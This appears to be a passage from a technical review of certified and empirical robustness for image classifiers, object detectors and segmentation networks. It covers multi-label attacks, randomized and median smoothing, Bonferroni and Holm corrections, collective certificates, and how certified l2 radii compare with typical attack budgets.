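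Their algorithm builds the set one label at a time. For each label not yet in the set, it divides the size of the label's score by the norm of its gradient to estimate how far the image must move to flip the label. A label with a score of 2 and a gradient norm of 4 has a ratio of 0.5, so the algorithm adds it before a label with a score of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, even though the classifier is more confident about the first label. PGD then flips all the chosen labels together, and the search continues until the budget runs out. Reaching five of 20 labels takes four attacks, compared with 94 for a plain greedy search that tries every candidate. The plain search is guaranteed to reach at least a quarter of the best value of an objective that counts flipped labels and subtracts a penalty for the perturbation.

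Yang and colleagues also tried raising the total loss, but this flipped fewer labels, for the same reason that plain cross-entropy is weak against segmentation networks. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) links attackability to how well an attack on one label carries over to the others. This is consistent with the argument of Mao and colleagues that related outputs fail together under attack.

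Another result of Yang and colleagues fits it less well. A penalty that pushes the classifier's final layer towards low rank protected the classifier more than adversarial training did, but reduced its accuracy. A low-rank layer makes the class scores depend on fewer shared directions, which ought to help an attacker. But the penalty also shrinks the weights, which may explain the benefit.

A search of this kind finds labels that an attacker can flip. It does not show that the remaining labels are safe.

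### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can give that guarantee for large networks. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, build on the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. The answer cannot change under any perturbation with an l2 norm up to

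R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common class and p_B is that of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 0.5, about 0.67 for 0.75 and about 1.64 for 0.95. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.25 and 75% of the copies are labelled "dog", the radius is at least about 0.17.

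The guarantee works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the share of "dog" answers can fall. In the worst case, a shift of 0.67σ lowers it from 75% to 50%. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's design or how the attacker found the perturbation.

Noise with a σ of 0.25, about 64 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, is heavy enough that the model needs training on noisy images or a denoiser in front of it. The defender also has to estimate the probability p_A from samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that p_A is above about 0.93, which limits the radius to about 0.37 at this noise level.

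### Median smoothing for detectors

A detector also outputs box coordinates, which a vote cannot determine. Averaging the coordinates gives weak guarantees because a few extreme values can move an average a long way. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use the median instead, and describe their method as the first certified defence for object detectors.

Under any perturbation with an l2 norm below ε, the median of a coordinate stays between two percentiles of its values on noisy copies of the original image:

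lower percentile = Φ( −ε/σ ), upper percentile = Φ( ε/σ )

Φ is the inverse of the function in the radius formula and turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. Chiang and colleagues use ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of a box has a median position of 100 pixels, and 85% of the noisy copies place it between 92 and 110, with 7.5% below that range and 7.5% above it. No perturbation within the budget can then move the median outside that range.

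This requires knowing which box in one copy corresponds to which box in another. A detector outputs lists of varying length in no fixed order, so an extra dog at the top of one copy's list moves every later entry down a place. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes into bins by label and by position on a 3 by 3 grid, then order the boxes in each bin by location and pad the list with placeholder entries. A dog that appears in only some copies then doesn't shift the entries for cars.

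Each box now has a range for each of its four coordinates. Chiang and colleagues build the 16 boxes that combine the ends of those ranges and take the one with the lowest IoU with the real object. A box is certified if this lowest IoU is above 0.5 and the box's label is the same at both percentiles. To compute certified precision, they divide the number of certified boxes by the largest number of boxes that any allowed perturbation could produce.

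They tested three detectors on the 5,000 COCO test images, with 2,000 noisy copies per image. The scores are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Ordinary | Smoothed, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66 | 31.93 | 4.21 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28 | 30.53 | 1.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47 | 29.89 | 1.54 |

Much of the method's performance comes from matching and denoising. YOLOv3's certified score was 1.24 when boxes were sorted by confidence without bins, and 0.44 without the denoiser.

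Chiang and colleagues also ran DAG against the smoothed YOLOv3, and recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the certificate is probably very loose, which is consistent with the gap between the certified score of 4 and the clean score of 32. But their attack was modest, with 20 steps and five noisy samples for each gradient, so a stronger one might do more damage. Running time is a more certain problem. The smoothed detector has to process 2,000 copies of each image, so a detector that normally handles 40 frames per second would need 50 seconds for one.

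### One certificate per pixel

Segmentation needs no box matching, but it has far more outputs than detection. Treating the whole label map as a single answer fails because almost every noisy copy of the image gets a map that differs from the others in at least one pixel, so no map wins a majority. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius also fails, because one unstable pixel on the edge of an object can make that radius zero.

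Fischer and colleagues let the model abstain on such pixels. A pixel gets a label only if the probability of its most common class is above a fixed threshold τ. All labelled pixels share the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and 0.41 for τ = 0.95. Most abstentions fall where different classes meet.

Certifying many pixels raises the chance that at least one certificate is false. A defender might accept a 0.1% risk of wrongly certifying each pixel. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so if all of them were borderline, about 2,100 could receive false certificates. Fischer and colleagues aim to limit the risk of even one false certificate in the whole image to 0.1%.

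Each pixel gets a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement between the samples if the true probability of the label were only τ. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of pixels, which leaves about 5 in 10 billion for each. With τ = 0.75 and 100 samples, a single test would need 89 samples to agree, and the corrected test needs 98. The Holm correction is less strict but keeps the overall risk within the same limit. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each pixel that passes. Once nine tenths of the pixels have passed, the threshold is ten times higher and 97 matching samples are enough.

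Larger radii require more samples. With τ = 0.95 and only 100 samples, the p-value is 0.006 even when all the samples agree, so no pixel could pass the test. Fischer and colleagues used 500 samples for τ = 0.95.

The table shows results for 100 images from each dataset, using the HRNet network. Pascal Context contains photographs labeled with 59 classes. For the radii of 0.41 and 0.82, the network processed images shrunk to a quarter of their width and height.

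| Dataset and certified l2 radius | Pixels correct | mIoU | Pixels without a label | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary model | 97% | 81 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Cityscapes, 0.17 | 88% | 59 | 11% | 93 |
| Cityscapes, 0.41 | 83% | 42 | 11% | 229 |
| Cityscapes, 0.82 | 77% | 38 | 20% | 230 |
| Pascal Context, ordinary model | 77% | 42 | 0% | 0.2 |
| Pascal Context, 0.17 | 55% | 22 | 22% | 19 |
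| Pascal Context, 0.41 | 29% | 1 | 30% | 34 |
| Pascal Context, 0.82 | 10% | 0 | 61% | 33 |

The method works much better on street scenes than on varied photographs, partly because large areas of road, sky and building are easy to label even under noise. The fall in mIoU from 81 to 59 shows that accuracy drops more for the smaller classes. Shrinking the image helps at high noise because it averages the noise out. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.34, the method certified the correct label for 34% of Cityscapes pixels at full resolution and 86% at half resolution.

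A later method leaves fewer pixels unlabelled by giving unstable pixels a broader label, such as "vehicle" instead of "car". On 200 Pascal Context images at a radius of 0.17, *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that the share of unlabelled pixels fell from 20% to 16%. A score that gives less credit to broader labels rose only from 0.57 to 0.58.

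### Certificates for all labels together

Certifying each pixel separately can underestimate how many labels must stay unchanged under any single perturbation. Suppose a road pixel's label changes if one image value rises by 1, and a car pixel's label changes if the same value falls by 1. With a perturbation budget of 1, either label can be changed, so separate checks certify neither pixel. But one perturbation cannot both raise and lower the value, so it can change only one of the two labels.

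The difference lies in the order of two operations:

separate count = Σ over labels of ( minimum over perturbations of [label survives] )

collective count = minimum over perturbations of ( Σ over labels of [label survives] )

In the separate count, the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each label. In the example, this count is 0 and the collective count is 1. Chiang et al. and Fischer et al. both certify each output separately.

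*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski et al., 2023; first published in 2021) was the first work to certify many outputs against one shared perturbation. It covers networks that label the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation database, where each label depends only on nearby nodes. An attacker who wants to flip labels in distant parts of the graph must divide the budget between them. On the Citeseer database, accounting for this raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351.

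Their method relies on the attacker having to divide the budget between parts of the image. It ignores conflicts between opposite changes because it uses only the size of each change, so a rise of 1 and a fall of 1 count the same. In the example of the road and car pixels, it would still certify neither label. The method helps when the two pixels depend on different parts of the image. If each pixel's label flips after a squared change of 1 in its own half, an attacker with a squared budget of 1.5 can flip either label but not both. This requires a budget that adds up changes across the image, as the l2 norm does. Under an l-infinity budget, which most segmentation attacks use, the attacker can change both halves by the full amount.

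In a typical segmentation network, every label depends somewhat on the whole image but mostly on the area around the pixel. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, adapted smoothing to this. They divide the image into a grid and, for the pixels in each cell, add little noise nearby and more noise far away. A label is then safe against a perturbation δ if

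Σ over image values d of δ_d² / s_d² < ( Φ⁻¹(q) )²

where s_d is the noise level at value d and q is the probability of the label under noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, this is the ordinary radius formula.

For example, suppose an image has two cells, with noise of 0.15 inside a pixel's own cell and 1.0 in the other, and q is 0.95 for one pixel in each cell. The attacker needs an l2 norm of about 0.25 to threaten one pixel and about 0.35 to threaten both, so at least one label must stay unchanged if the norm is between those values. For thousands of pixels, an optimisation program finds how to divide the budget to threaten the most labels.

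Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on 100 Pascal VOC images at half resolution, using a small segmentation network. In one setting, combining the certificates collectively raised the largest radius at which any labels could be certified from 0.45 to 1.15. But at 10,240 samples per pixel, a grid of 15 cells needs 15 sets of noisy images, or 153,600 network runs. Ordinary smoothing with the same number of runs did better over most of the range, which largely cancels the gain.

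### Certified radii and attack budgets

Smoothing certifies an l2 radius, while most attacks in this field cap the change to each pixel value. The two can be compared because changing D values by the same amount gives an l2 norm of √D times that amount. The table shows each certified radius spread evenly over the image, and the l2 norm of a perturbation that changes every value by 8 levels, a common budget. The YOLOv3 figures assume an input of 416 by 416 pixels.

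| Certificate | Certified l2 radius | Same radius as an even change, in levels | l2 norm of an 8-level perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.36 | 0.13 | 22.6 |
| HRNet, Pascal Context | 0.17 | 0.05 | 26.1 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 0.41 | 0.04 | 78.7 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 0.82 | 0.08 | 78.7 |

The attack budgets are 60 to 190 times larger than the certified radii. The tests of LipSSD, which gives no certificate, used l2 budgets of up to 5, also well above these radii.

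The gap is much smaller for attacks that use small perturbations. The visibility figures that Xie and colleagues reported for DAG in 2017 correspond to l2 norms of roughly 0.65 to 1.3 on a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels. The largest certified radii fall inside that range, so they are about as large as the perturbations that defeated undefended networks. But on Pascal Context, the model certified at a radius of 0.82 labels only 10% of the pixels correctly.

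### Random perturbations and wrong labels

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee that scales to modern segmentation networks. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues draw random perturbations from a chosen distribution and measure how far each one moves the network's logits. With 999 draws, a new draw from the same distribution has at least a 99% chance of moving them no further than the 990th smallest of those movements. If the resulting range for a pixel's original class lies entirely above the ranges for all other classes, they count the pixel as robust. Because a box-shaped range over millions of logits is very loose, they first clip the outputs to a tighter shape built from sampled outputs and then bound only the error that clipping introduces. They report much less conservative results than earlier methods on four datasets, including Cityscapes.

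Smoothing also uses random samples, but it uses them to estimate a probability, and its guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius. The guarantee of Hashemi and colleagues covers a typical random perturbation, and an attacker does not choose at random. A network could therefore pass a test on random perturbations and still fail completely under attack. Similarly, shuffled DAG perturbations did almost no harm to the networks that the original perturbations broke.

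Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even a worst-case certificate does not show that a label is correct, because it gives only the distance to the nearest possible change of label. Their example is a classifier that ignores the image and gives the same answer 75% of the time. It gets a certificate for every image and is usually wrong.

An attacked image can have a certificate too. If the attacker stayed within the certified radius, the label matches the one for the clean image, although that label may be wrong. If the attacker exceeded the radius and pushed the image well into the region of a wrong class, smoothing will certify the wrong label. The defender sees only the attacked image and cannot tell the two cases apart. Published tests of certified accuracy avoid this problem because researchers, unlike a deployed system, start from clean images and know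 the true labels. Cullen and colleagues also advise showing certificates only to trusted users, since an attacker can learn from the radius the minimum distance to a change of label.
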